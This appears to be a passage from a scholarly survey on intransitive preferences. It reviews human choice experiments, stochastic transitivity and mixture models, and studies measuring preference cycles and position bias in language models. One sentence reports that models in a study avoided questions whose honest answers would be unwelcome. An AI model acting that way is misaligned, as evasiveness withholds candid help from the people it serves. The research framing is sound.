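| Testing a hypothesis without confusing several causes | not used | 0.22 |
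| Judging a decision apart from how it turned out | not used | 0.17 |
| Judging a decision apart from how easily it might have turned out better | not used | 0.21 |

The psychologists scored the last three tasks for bias, so the table reverses the signs of those correlations so that a positive number always means that students with higher SAT scores did better. All the correlations were statistically significant. A combined score for the second experiment correlated with the SAT at 0.55, which corresponds to about 30% of the variation between students in that score. Students who did well on one task also tended to do well on others, with correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40.

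These results refute the claim that all errors are random lapses, but not the claim that all errors are performance errors in the wider sense, because something can mask an agent's capacity for years without removing it. A student who is always careless, or who panics in every test, would do badly on both the reasoning tasks and the SAT despite having the ability to do better.

Stanovich and West put lasting shortages of memory or processing power, which Cohen had sometimes counted as performance errors, in a separate category called computational limitations. A person with such a limitation would fail again on a second attempt. Stanovich and West treat this as a capacity failure but not as irrational, since it makes little sense to fault people for not using a method that their brains cannot carry out. An example would be someone who fails to notice a cycle because she cannot keep forty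 preferences in mind. This standard depends on the individual, whereas Lasonen-Aarnio's depends on what is feasible for human beings in general, so Stanovich and West's is more lenient toward Martin.

Stanovich and West took a strong correlation with cognitive ability as a sign of computational limitation, but concluded that such limits explain only part of the errors. On every task, some students whose cognitive ability scores were below the group's average found the right answer. If limited cognitive ability did not stop them, it probably did not stop most of their classmates either. Stanovich and West thought that some of the remaining difference between students might be a real difference in rationality. They acknowledged that computational limits would matter more outside universities.

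They also used the correlations to assess the standards themselves. They argued that if abler and more reflective people tend to favour an answer, that is some evidence that it is correct. This is a partial reply to Cohen, because the abler students favoured the experimenters' answer on all the tasks in the table.

However, the method gave an awkward result on a problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects the disease but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take it, about 50 healthy people and one sick person will test positive, so someone with a positive result has about a 2% chance of being sick. Students who put the chance above 90% had higher cognitive ability than those who put it below 10%. Stanovich and West suggested that the textbook standard might not suit such problems. But the arithmetic is hard to dispute when nothing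 else is known about the person, and ability seems more likely to be an unreliable guide to which standard is right.

None of these tasks involved transitivity. They show that errors in reasoning are often systematic, but concluding the same about cyclic preferences would be a further step.

### Showing people their own violations

A more direct approach is to show people that they have broken a rule and see whether they want to change their choices. Slovic and Tversky did this in 1974 with the sure-thing principle. Suppose you are choosing between two lotteries with 100 tickets each, and tickets 26 to 100 pay the same prize in both. The principle requires you to ignore those tickets and choose based on the first 25. If the organiser changes the shared prize, your choice should stay the same, but many people's choices change.

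Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, showed them an argument against the pattern they had chosen, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine note in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026) that Humphrey and Kruse have since replicated this result. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 147 people chose for real money and 60 of them broke the principle. After reading an argument for it, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it. But 33 of the 87 who had first obeyed it switched to breaking it after reading an opposing argument, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61.

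If the experimenters had questioned only the violators, the 53% who changed their minds would all have seemed to be correcting a mistake. Some of them may really have been, since only 38% of the people who had obeyed the principle changed their minds. But when that many people can be talked out of choices that already fit a principle, a change of mind is not strong evidence of a performance error by itself.

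Slovic and Tversky's participants had never said that they wanted to obey the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked their participants about this first. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and offered them six rules of rational choice, including transitivity. Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries, and could adopt the rule to make choices for them. Someone who adopted transitivity, and chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A rather than C if that decision counted for payment. Someone who did not adopt it would make that choice herself.

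To check whether people would adopt any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule. Reversed transitivity, for example, picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. While 83% of participants adopted transitivity, only 11% adopted its reverse.

The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Of those who had adopted transitivity, 43% broke it at least once. Finally, the computer showed each participant every conflict between her choices and a rule she had adopted. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

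| Response to a conflict | All six rules (468 conflicts) | Transitivity (41) | Reversed transitivity (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 17% | 23% |
| Changed both, or changed choices but still broke the rule | 3% | 12% | 27% |

The transitivity results look like good evidence that most of these participants regarded their own violations as mistakes. Nobody changed their choices to fit reversed transitivity, so they were not simply deferring to whichever rule was on the screen. But the numbers are small, since 66% of 41 conflicts is only 27.

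Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data, taking into account that many of the conflicts came from the same people. They found that participants were reliably more willing to change their choices for the real rule than for its reverse in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second rule says that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is not available. They caution that in two of the three tests of transitivity, one lottery was clearly better than the others, so the few violations there probably came from inattention and were easy to correct.

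Bayle and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 451 people, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had adopted and broken that rule corrected about 21% of their violations on average, compared with 71% in the original laboratory experiment. They were still more willing to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its reverse, but the large drop suggests that the correction rate depends heavily on the setting. The rate for transitivity might also fall online.

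*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that violations are usually mistakes. It reports a modified version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that covered four rules, including transitivity. Of the violations that could be clearly interpreted, nearly 70% were intentional. This figure pools the four rules, so it does not show how many people break transitivity on purpose. But anyone who does is in Fred's position, and their choices are evidence of disagreement with the standard rather than of a failure to meet it.

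### What a revision proves

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not keep it once she understood the rule and what it implied for her choices. They take no position on how mistakes arise, so a mistake in their sense can be either a performance error or a capacity failure.

A participant who revises her choices to fit transitivity shows that she accepts the standard and can put three lotteries in order with considerable help. The computer found the conflict, matched her choices to the coloured circles and explained what she would have chosen if she had followed the rule. Even Martin might be able to correct a cycle under those conditions. A participant may also have gained the ability from the explanation, as Ignorant John did from his reading.

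Wanting to follow a rule did not seem to help people follow it. Across all six rules, participants broke the rules they had adopted in 30% of tests and the rules they had declined in 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One would expect this result if people accept the rules but often fail to notice when a rule applies, and also if many of them cannot apply the rules without help.

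A refusal to revise also doesn't prove incapacity. Participants could leave a conflict in place with no effort, and some may have been tired. Tiredness could explain why they left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, but the difference could also be due to chance.

The experiment lacked two checks on what the revisions meant. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not let people revise choices that already fitted a rule, because they expected the extra questions to tire them, although Humphrey and Kruse's results suggest that this comparison matters. They also did not test participants on new sets of lotteries after the revisions, without displaying conflicts or giving explanations. Even if participants had chosen transitively in such a test, they might have acquired the capacity during the experiment. A group that went straight to the new lotteries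 after a rest, without seeing any explanation, would help to settle that. If this group did just as well, the explanation could not be what gave people the ability.

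## How can a real preference cycle be told apart from noise?

A cycle of choices that appears once may be an accident, so researchers can test for one by asking the same questions again. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, repeatedly offered students choices between gambles and reported that some kept choosing in cycles over five weeks. Researchers have argued ever since about whether those students had cyclic preferences or only variable ones.

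### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used five gambles, each offering a chance to win a sum of money and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Students saw each payoff as a number and each probability as the black part of a disc, so they could compare payoffs exactly but probabilities only by eye. Tversky expected some of them to choose the larger payoff when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

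Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight who chose in roughly this way. They came back once a week for five weeks. By the end, each had chosen between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. The pairs appeared in random order, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

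The majority choices of six of the eight students formed cycles, and Tversky reported that five of these results were statistically significant. Student 1 took the larger payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, 60% to 70% when the gambles were two steps apart, 40% to 45% at three steps, and 15% between a and e. So the student usually chose a over c, c over e, and e over a.

Tversky explained this with a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. Suppose a student ignores any difference in probability of 2/24 or less. The odds differ by 2/24 between a and c, and again between c and e, so he takes a over c and c over e, each time for 50 cents more. But between a and e the odds differ by 4/24, which he notices, so he takes e for its better odds. Student 4 described his own choices in nearly these terms. When Tversky asked him whether choosing like this might make his preferences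 intransitive, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

### What is a preference when the answers vary?

Student 1 chose a over d in 9 of 20 choices. He may have preferred d all along and made many mistakes, or preferred a on some days and d on others, or had no preference between them. Tversky dealt with this by defining preference by majority. A person prefers x to y when P(x,y), the probability of choosing x from that pair, is more than ½.

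Transitivity then becomes a condition on probabilities, known as stochastic transitivity. Its weak and strong forms both apply when

P(x,y) ≥ ½ and P(y,z) ≥ ½.

The weak form then requires

P(x,z) ≥ ½,

and the strong form requires

P(x,z) ≥ max{P(x,y), P(y,z)}.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) gives an example in which someone chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that they choose x over z more often than not, while strong stochastic transitivity requires that they do so at least 80% of the time.

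Anyone with a single ranking and simple random noise satisfies the strong form. Suppose a person assigns each option a fixed value *u*, but every time she looks at an option, her impression of it is off by a random amount ε. These errors are independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every option. She chooses x over y when *u*(x) + εₓ is greater than *u*(y) + ε_y, so

P(x,y) = F(*u*(x) − *u*(y)),

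where F(*d*) is the probability that ε_y − εₓ is less than *d*. F rises with *d*, and F(0) = ½ because either error is equally likely to be the larger. So if x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, then *u*(x) ≥ *u*(y) ≥ *u*(z). The gap in value between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as each of them, and P(x,z) is at least as large as each of the other probabilities. With one common choice of F, gaps of 1 give probabilities of 73% for each neighbouring pair and 88% for x over z.

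Student 1 chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time. Under this model, he should have chosen a over e at least 70% of the time, but he did so only 15% of the time. Even if some pairs are harder than others, a person with one fixed ranking satisfies the weak form as long as she errs less than half the time on every pair. A real violation of the weak form therefore rules out a single ranking with occasional mistakes, but it doesn't rule out several rankings.

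### Several rankings in one person

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student named Jim who repeatedly offers his adviser two meeting places to choose from. He offers each pair 30 times. She picks the alumni center (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times each. Her majority choices form a cycle, but she always picks the place nearer to her classroom, which is in a different building on each of the three days she teaches (Monday, Wednesday and Friday). Her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB, so every choice she makes follows a transitive ranking.

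Her choices fit a mixture of rankings, a model in which her ranking may change from one choice to the next. Such a mixture can produce a majority cycle, but the six possible strict rankings of three options limit how strong that cycle can be.

| Ranking, best first | A over B | B over C | C over A | Number true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| BCA | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| CAB | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
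| ACB | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| BAC | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| CBA | No | No | Yes | 1 |

If all three statements were true, the preferences would form a cycle, and if none were true they would form the reverse cycle. A ranking always makes one or two of them true. If a person uses one of the first three rankings a fraction *q* of the time, the average number of true statements is 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. That average is also the sum of the three choice probabilities, so

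1 ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

Jim's adviser has a sum of exactly 2 and passes. Someone who made each of the three choices 60% of the time would pass more easily, with a sum of 1.8, and would still have a majority cycle. Another adviser in the same example picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. His majority choices form the ranking ABC, but no mixture of rankings could produce his choice rates, because they sum to 2.1. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) apply both conditions to Meta's Llama models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* and point out that neither the weak form nor the mixture model implies the other.

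If there are at most five options and every set of three passes this sum test, some mixture of rankings can produce the choice probabilities. The test therefore suits Tversky's five gambles.

### A second look at the evidence

Student 1's probabilities for a over c, c over e and e over a add up to 2.15, above the maximum of 2 for a mixture. But he made only 20 choices per pair, and someone whose true sum is 2 will sometimes show a higher one by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues applied a statistical test that allows for this. Six of Tversky's eight students had choice proportions that no mixture could produce exactly, but only Student 3's violation was clearly significant, and Student 6's was borderline. Since Tversky had selected these students for their tendency to choose in circles, Regenwetter and colleagues thought one significant result in the group might be due to chance.

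They also reran the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. One set of gambles had Tversky's probabilities and updated payoffs of $22.40 to $28.00. In another set, every gamble had the same average winnings, which should make the choices harder. In a third, the prizes were vouchers for things like paperbacks or movie rentals. Each student again chose 20 times within each pair. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two departed significantly from a mixture of rankings, and both came from the same student.

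A test that almost everyone passes may be too easy, so Regenwetter and colleagues checked its power. They simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that no mixture could produce, and the test correctly rejected 77% of them. They also reanalysed 107 data sets from earlier experiments and found significant violations in four. But each of those data sets pooled many people's choices, so a few people with stable cycles could easily go unnoticed among many with ordinary rankings.

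The new experiment also shows why counting circular triples is a poor measure. Each student produced 200 triples per set of gambles, ten in each of 20 repetitions. In the set with equal average winnings, one student's choices fit a mixture perfectly despite containing 49 circular triples. The student who failed the test had 29 in the set based on Tversky's gambles.

### Keeping the answers together

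The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is weak, but he thinks the sum test cannot settle whether they are real. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares two imaginary people who each face the same three pairwise choices in 100 separate blocks.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks that follow ABC | 33 | 0 |
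| Blocks that follow CAB | 33 | 0 |
| Blocks that follow BCA | 34 | 0 |
| Blocks with A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Blocks with the reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| Times A chosen over B | 66 | 66 |
| Times B chosen over C | 67 | 66 |
| Times C chosen over A | 67 | 66 |

The first person never chooses in a circle and the second always does, yet their totals for each pair are almost the same, and both pass the sum test. A researcher can tell them apart only by looking at which answers occurred together. This is no longer possible for Tversky's students, because nobody kept their data in a form that shows this.

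Birnbaum's alternative is a "true and error" model. It assumes that a person's true preferences, which may or may not be transitive, stay fixed within a block of questions, while random errors affect individual answers. The researcher asks each question twice per block. Suppose the person truly prefers option S to option R with probability *p*, and makes an error on this question with probability *e*. She chooses S both times with probability

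*p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*²,

and switches between the two with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), whatever *p* is. The rate of switching therefore reveals the rate of error. If people switch 18% of the time, for instance, the error rate is 10%.

Errors alone rarely produce the same cycle twice. With an error rate of 10% on every question, someone whose true ranking is ABC will choose A over B, B over C and C over A about 8% of the time. In a block that asks each question twice, that person will show this cycle both times less than 1% of the time, while someone who truly has the cycle will show it both times about 53% of the time.

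In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007), 327 people chose twice between gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times larger. The true and error model fit their repeated answers to each question. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only about 1% of participants had truly intransitive preferences among the three gambles they analysed with this model.

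Birnbaum also questions the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' statistics that each choice is a fresh draw from the person's mixture. In their own data, 15 of the 18 students chose more similarly in repetitions closer together in time, which suggests that rankings drift or that people learn as they go. He adds that a mixture without errors is sometimes too easy to reject. For example, the adviser whose sum was 2.1 might have had one fixed ranking and made more mistakes on one pair than on the others. So neither passing nor failing the sum test establishes whether someone's preferences are transitive or cyclic.

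One student in the Illinois experiment passed Regenwetter and colleagues' test, but a possible cycle appears when the answers from each repetition are analyzed together. This student usually chose the $25.20 gamble over the $23.80, the $26.60 over the $25.20, and the $28.00 over the $26.60, but also the $23.80 over the $28.00. All four choices occurred together in 12 of the 20 repetitions. If each choice were a separate draw from a mixture of rankings, this could happen in at most 32% of repetitions on average, so 12 or more would be very unlikely. Birnbaum still leaves open whether the cycle is real, because there were five possible sets of four gambles in which a striking result could have appeared by chance.

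### How many people have stable cycles?

More recent work has found cycles more often. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) examined 116 participants from Tversky's experiment and four replications. Using improved statistical methods, they found significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity for three of Tversky's eight students. They also report that earlier analyses of the replications found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants and against a mixture of rankings for about a quarter.

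They also compared Tversky's threshold rule with a rule in which every difference counts. Tversky described a general version of this rule, the additive difference model, in which a person compares two options one feature at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. Fred, the diner in Baumann's example, compares lunches this way. Tversky proved that when options differ in two features, such preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if both kinds of difference count in the same way, apart from a change of units. Fred's preferences don't meet this condition, because differences in taste add up for him but differences in price don't.

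Ranyard and colleagues use a simple version for Tversky's gambles. If two gambles are *d* steps apart in the table, Student 1's probability of choosing the larger payoff is

1 / (1 + exp(−(2.52 − 0.98*d*))).

| Steps apart | Predicted choice of larger payoff | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

His choices shifted gradually towards the better odds, whereas a sharp threshold would have produced a sudden jump. In the Bayesian comparison, the gradual rule explained cyclic choices better for five of Tversky's students, and the threshold rule explained them better for one.

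Birnbaum had already doubted the threshold rule. He reports a test with Gutierrez in which 95% of people preferred a gamble with a 5% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25 to one with a 5% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25. When the 5% chance rose to 95% in both gambles, only 7% still preferred the first. Someone who compares one feature at a time should not change her mind, because the two gambles in each pair have the same probability. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. He suggests that if Tversky's cycles were real, the students may have valued each gamble as a whole but treated two discs as the same when they looked the same.

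*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually choose more slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to reverse their choice. If noise caused most cycles, most of them should therefore contain at least one slow choice. In one earlier data set, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 21% of possible cycles, and 54% of those violations consisted entirely of fast choices. In another, the figures were 15% and 90%. The violations often involved a series of small trade-offs that people accepted one at a time but rejected when combined.

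Fast choices alone do not rule out a mixture of rankings, since Jim's adviser could answer instantly every day of the week. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter test, based on both choice frequencies and response times, that allows for changing rankings and any form of noise. They conclude that a substantial share of the violations reflects truly intransitive preferences. The test assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, which many experiments support.

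These estimates of how common cycles are measure different things. Birnbaum and Gutierrez's 1% is the share of people with a true cycle among three particular gambles, while Ranyard and colleagues count people whose choices among five gambles fit a transitive model badly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count cycles rather than people. Some of the studies also screened their participants, and most used gambles designed to produce cycles. A minority of people probably have stable cycles among such gambles, but none of these figures shows how common they are in everyday life.

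### What the models imply about capacity

Of these models, noise around a single ranking is the closest to a performance error. The person has an order of preference, and something like a misread disc sometimes makes her depart from it. But choices that fit this model are not enough to show that someone has the capacity for transitive preferences. Coin tosses satisfy both forms of stochastic transitivity, because every probability is ½, and pass the sum test with a total of 1.5. The choices of the Illinois student with 49 circular triples out of 200 fit a mixture perfectly, although coin tosses would produce about 50. Martin, whose injury left him unable to compare similar cheeses reliably, might pass all these tests too. To credit someone with the capacity, an observer would also want error rates well below half, and preferably evidence that errors become less frequent when the options are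 easier to tell apart.

A stable cycle that comes from a rule is hard to call a performance error. If Student 1 weighed payoffs against odds in the same way for five weeks, any fault would lie in the rule itself rather than in a slip, which makes it what Samuels and colleagues call a competence error. He might still have had the capacity to rank the gambles. Tversky gave another 36 students several sets of gambles, and 13 met his criterion for circular choices with the original set. When he doubled the steps in probability, only 6 did. At least seven students chose in a circle with one set but not the other, which suggests that their cycles depended on applying their rule to particular gambles rather than on a general inability to rank them.

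Tversky also asked students to choose between college applicants. Among the students he had selected, about 31% of triples were circular, more than coin tosses would produce. When one student saw his cycles, he said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the threshold rule, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose. Most participants said that people should be transitive, and people in later revision experiments often changed their choices to make them transitive. Tversky doubted that the behaviour was necessarily irrational, because a rule that simplifies difficult comparisons may work well outside experiments designed to exploit it. And if Birnbaum is right about the discs, the students were limited in how well they could tell them apart, which need not be a failure of rationality.

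Even if a person's choices come from a mixture of rankings, she may or may not lack a capacity. Jim's adviser never holds her three majority preferences at the same time, so she has no preference cycle and nothing to correct. Her rankings change for a good reason. Someone else might produce the same choice probabilities because she cannot keep any ranking in mind for long, and she may lack a capacity that the adviser has. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to find out what makes the rankings change and whether the person can keep one steady when she has reason to. The same problem arises for the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fit to language models.

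## How often do language models' choices run in circles?

Cycles are much easier to count in a language model than in a person, because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions in a day, each in a new conversation so that no answer influences the next. In most studies, more capable models have fewer cycles. But the rates depend heavily on which options the researchers compare and how they deal with a model's tendency to favour an option because of its place in the question.

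### From answers to a rate

Researchers usually measure cycles with forced choices. They show the model two options, labelled A and B, and tell it to pick one. They repeat the question, swap the order of the options, and work out which one wins each pair. The cycle rate is the share of triples (sets of three options) in which the results form a circle, with the first option beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first.

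Two of the eight possible patterns of winners are circular, so a model that flipped a fair coin for every pair would have a cycle rate of 25%. A rate of 15% is more than half of what random choice would produce.

The rate also depends on how researchers use the repeated answers. Suppose a model's leanings follow the ranking A, B, C, and it picks the higher-ranked option in each pair with probability *p*. If the researchers take one answer per pair, the triple is circular with probability

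*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a model ranks three options and, each time it compares two of them, independently picks the higher-ranked one with probability *p*. Its choices will form a cycle 25% of the time when *p* is 0.5, 9% when *p* is 0.9, and about 1% when *p* is 0.99. If researchers ask each question 20 times and take the majority answer, the rate for a model with *p* = 0.9 falls from 9% to almost zero.

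### When the first option always wins

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the question. If a model always answers "A" and researchers ask about each pair once, with the options in random order, chance decides every winner and the cycle rate is 25%. If they ask about each pair in both orders and average the answers, each option wins half the time, so every pair is a tie and the model has no cycles of strict preference.

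Neither figure shows how the model would order the options, because its answers do not depend on what the options are. Real models are less extreme, but many have enough position bias to affect the results.

### Five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak or a ceramic coffee mug to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question was asked ten times with the outcomes in each order, and the share of the 20 answers that favoured an outcome was taken as the probability that the model preferred it.

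They then drew triples at random and calculated the probability of a cycle, which fell steeply as models became more capable. The logarithm of this probability had a correlation of −0.79 with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. *Utility Engineering* puts the rate below 1% for the largest models, but it gives a logarithm of −1.61, or about 2.5%, for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

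The paper cites an appendix for the details of this calculation, but that appendix covers other matters. A simulated model that answered at random had a rate of about 33% (a logarithm of −0.484). Simply counting winners would have given 25%, so the researchers probably used another method. Even so, GPT-4o's rate was only about a thirteenth of the random model's.

The wide range of outcomes helps keep the rate of cycles low. An outcome that loses to both others cannot be part of a cycle, so a triple that includes the asteroid will almost never be circular, even if the model picks at random between the other two. Tversky, by contrast, chose gambles so similar that students struggled to compare them. A model could have few cycles among the 500 outcomes and still choose in circles among options as similar as his.

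Averaging over both orders may also hide some cycles. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference. (In close cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".) They support this by showing that utilities fitted to the averaged answers better predict a model's other choices.

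But GPT-4o may instead slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and have a stronger tendency to answer "A". It would then answer "A" in both orders, and a large enough change in the sum would still overcome that tendency. Averaging would record its slight preference as a tie. The researchers would therefore miss any cycle made up of such slight preferences, and cycles seem most likely when differences are small, as with the three boxes of Christmas ornaments.

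### Choosing a task and then doing it

The models in that study did not have to act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had each of 20 models from ten developers write "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then start the task it had picked.

For some of the tasks, Wang and colleagues used 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They added 20 "leisure" questions, designed to elicit the kind of essay models write when they can write anything. The other tasks came from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments, with 20 from each of nine industries. The researchers cut off the GDPval work after 300 tokens to save money, but the models chose without this information.

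Each question was compared only with its counterparts in the other categories, which gave 900 pairs and 2,400 triples. The GDPval tasks were compared in the same way, which gave 720 pairs and 1,680 triples.

The models had strong preferences. Nearly all of them liked the leisure questions best, and all of them tended to avoid ethical judgements and requests for product recommendations. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically large enough for the favourite to win 97% of the time. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. In a separate experiment, models chose between a long and a short version of the same task, and usually picked the short one more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

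On the Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles. The logarithm of the cycle probability had a correlation of −0.67 with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures general capability. More capable models also had stronger preferences, which may partly explain the result. If a model's leanings are transitive, its cycle rate of *p*(1 − *p*) falls as *p* rises, even if the order of its preferences stays the same. Strong preferences alone would not lower the rate, though, because a model with strong preferences in random order would still have a rate of about 25%.

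### What position bias does to the headline

Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the models' choices as they stood, without correcting for position. To measure position bias separately, they fitted a score to each task and a position bias α to each model, using the Elo scale familiar from chess. If the first task has score R₁ and the second has R₂, the model chooses the first with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂ + α)/400)).

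A model with an α of 200 picks the first of two equally attractive tasks 76% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 on the GDPval tasks, so it picked the first of two equally attractive tasks more than 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the second task, with an α of −639.

The bias also varied within a single model. DeepSeek V3 strongly favoured the second of two questions, but had almost no position bias on GDPval. Models that reason before they answer usually had less bias.

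Wang and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was 200 points or more in either direction. For GDPval, the table's figures for the full set of models use six other measures, such as release date and science test scores, and a few models lacked some of those measures.

| Tasks | Correlation between cycles and capability, full set | Without strongly biased models |
|---|---|---|
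| Quora-style questions | −0.67 (20 models, p < 0.01) | −0.60 (14 models, p = 0.02) |
| GDPval assignments | −0.41 to −0.63 (15 to 20 models) | −0.25 (13 models, p = 0.42) |

The trend for questions is weaker but still significant. A second analysis using only the models' rank order gave a correlation of −0.43, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). For work assignments, the trend is no longer significant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position bias may have inflated it.

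Capability may still make a difference on GDPval. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.35. The exclusions also removed five of the eight least capable models, which narrowed the range of capability and made a correlation harder to detect. The claim that more capable models choose in circles less often therefore has reasonable support for questions, but for work assignments, much of the apparent improvement may be a decline in position bias.

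Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because they think circular choices are incoherent whether position bias or an inconsistent set of values causes them. This is reasonable for someone who relies on the model's choices, but it does not help diagnose the cycles. Llama 3.3 70B might be able to rank the GDPval tasks and still start whichever one came first. Its cycles would then come from a bias that masks its preferences. If it has no preferences among the tasks, its choices are more like the coin tosses, which are not irrational.

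The most capable models in the study were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger ones, whose rates may differ.

### Tversky's gambles again

A cycle rate does not distinguish stable cyclic preferences from cycles that arise by chance. To tell them apart, Song and colleagues applied the kind of statistical test that psychologists use on people to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models chose between pairs of gambles from five sets of five, and three of the sets were based on Tversky's gambles. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, with six ways of writing the odds and prizes and ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all. Combining the two orders gave 20 answers from each model to each question in each format.

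They then compared two models of transitive choice, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with an unrestricted model that allowed any choice probabilities. The data clearly favoured the unrestricted model in 11 of 600 comparisons. Ten of these counted against a mixture of rankings and only one against weak stochastic transitivity. Seven came from one language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

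All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or following instructions. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, produced none. Song and colleagues suspect that the tuning contributed to the violations, perhaps by making the models' answers more variable.

But the base models may have passed only because they had no definite leanings between the gambles. A model that chose at random would have passed, and so would one that always chose Gamble 1, because merging the two orders would put all its choice probabilities at exactly 50%. If tuning gives a model definite leanings for the first time, it also makes failure possible. Clear violations were rare on these gambles, but that does not show that the base models had transitive preferences.

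The format also seemed to matter, since six of the 11 violations occurred when the prize had a dollar sign and the odds were a percentage. The numbers are too small to be sure, but if a cycle depends on how the gambles are written, it is poor evidence of a general inability to rank them.

### Consistent order, inconsistent numbers

Transitive choices can still be inconsistent in other ways. Some software uses a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for something, then makes decisions for that person based on the estimates. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with each other.

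Suppose two hotel rooms each cost $200, and a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $260 for the first and $230 for the second. If asked how much more the first room could cost before the traveller stopped preferring it, the model should answer $30. Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, questions like these. They wrote nine descriptions of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, and asked each of 300 questions 15 times.

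No model's average answers fitted a single set of dollar values for all nine descriptions. The best-fitting values were off by about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Direct comparisons of two options often disagreed with the difference between their separate valuations. Depending on the model, the gap was too large to explain by chance in 42% to 88% of cases. But the two methods clearly favoured opposite options in only 19 of 288 cases across the six models.

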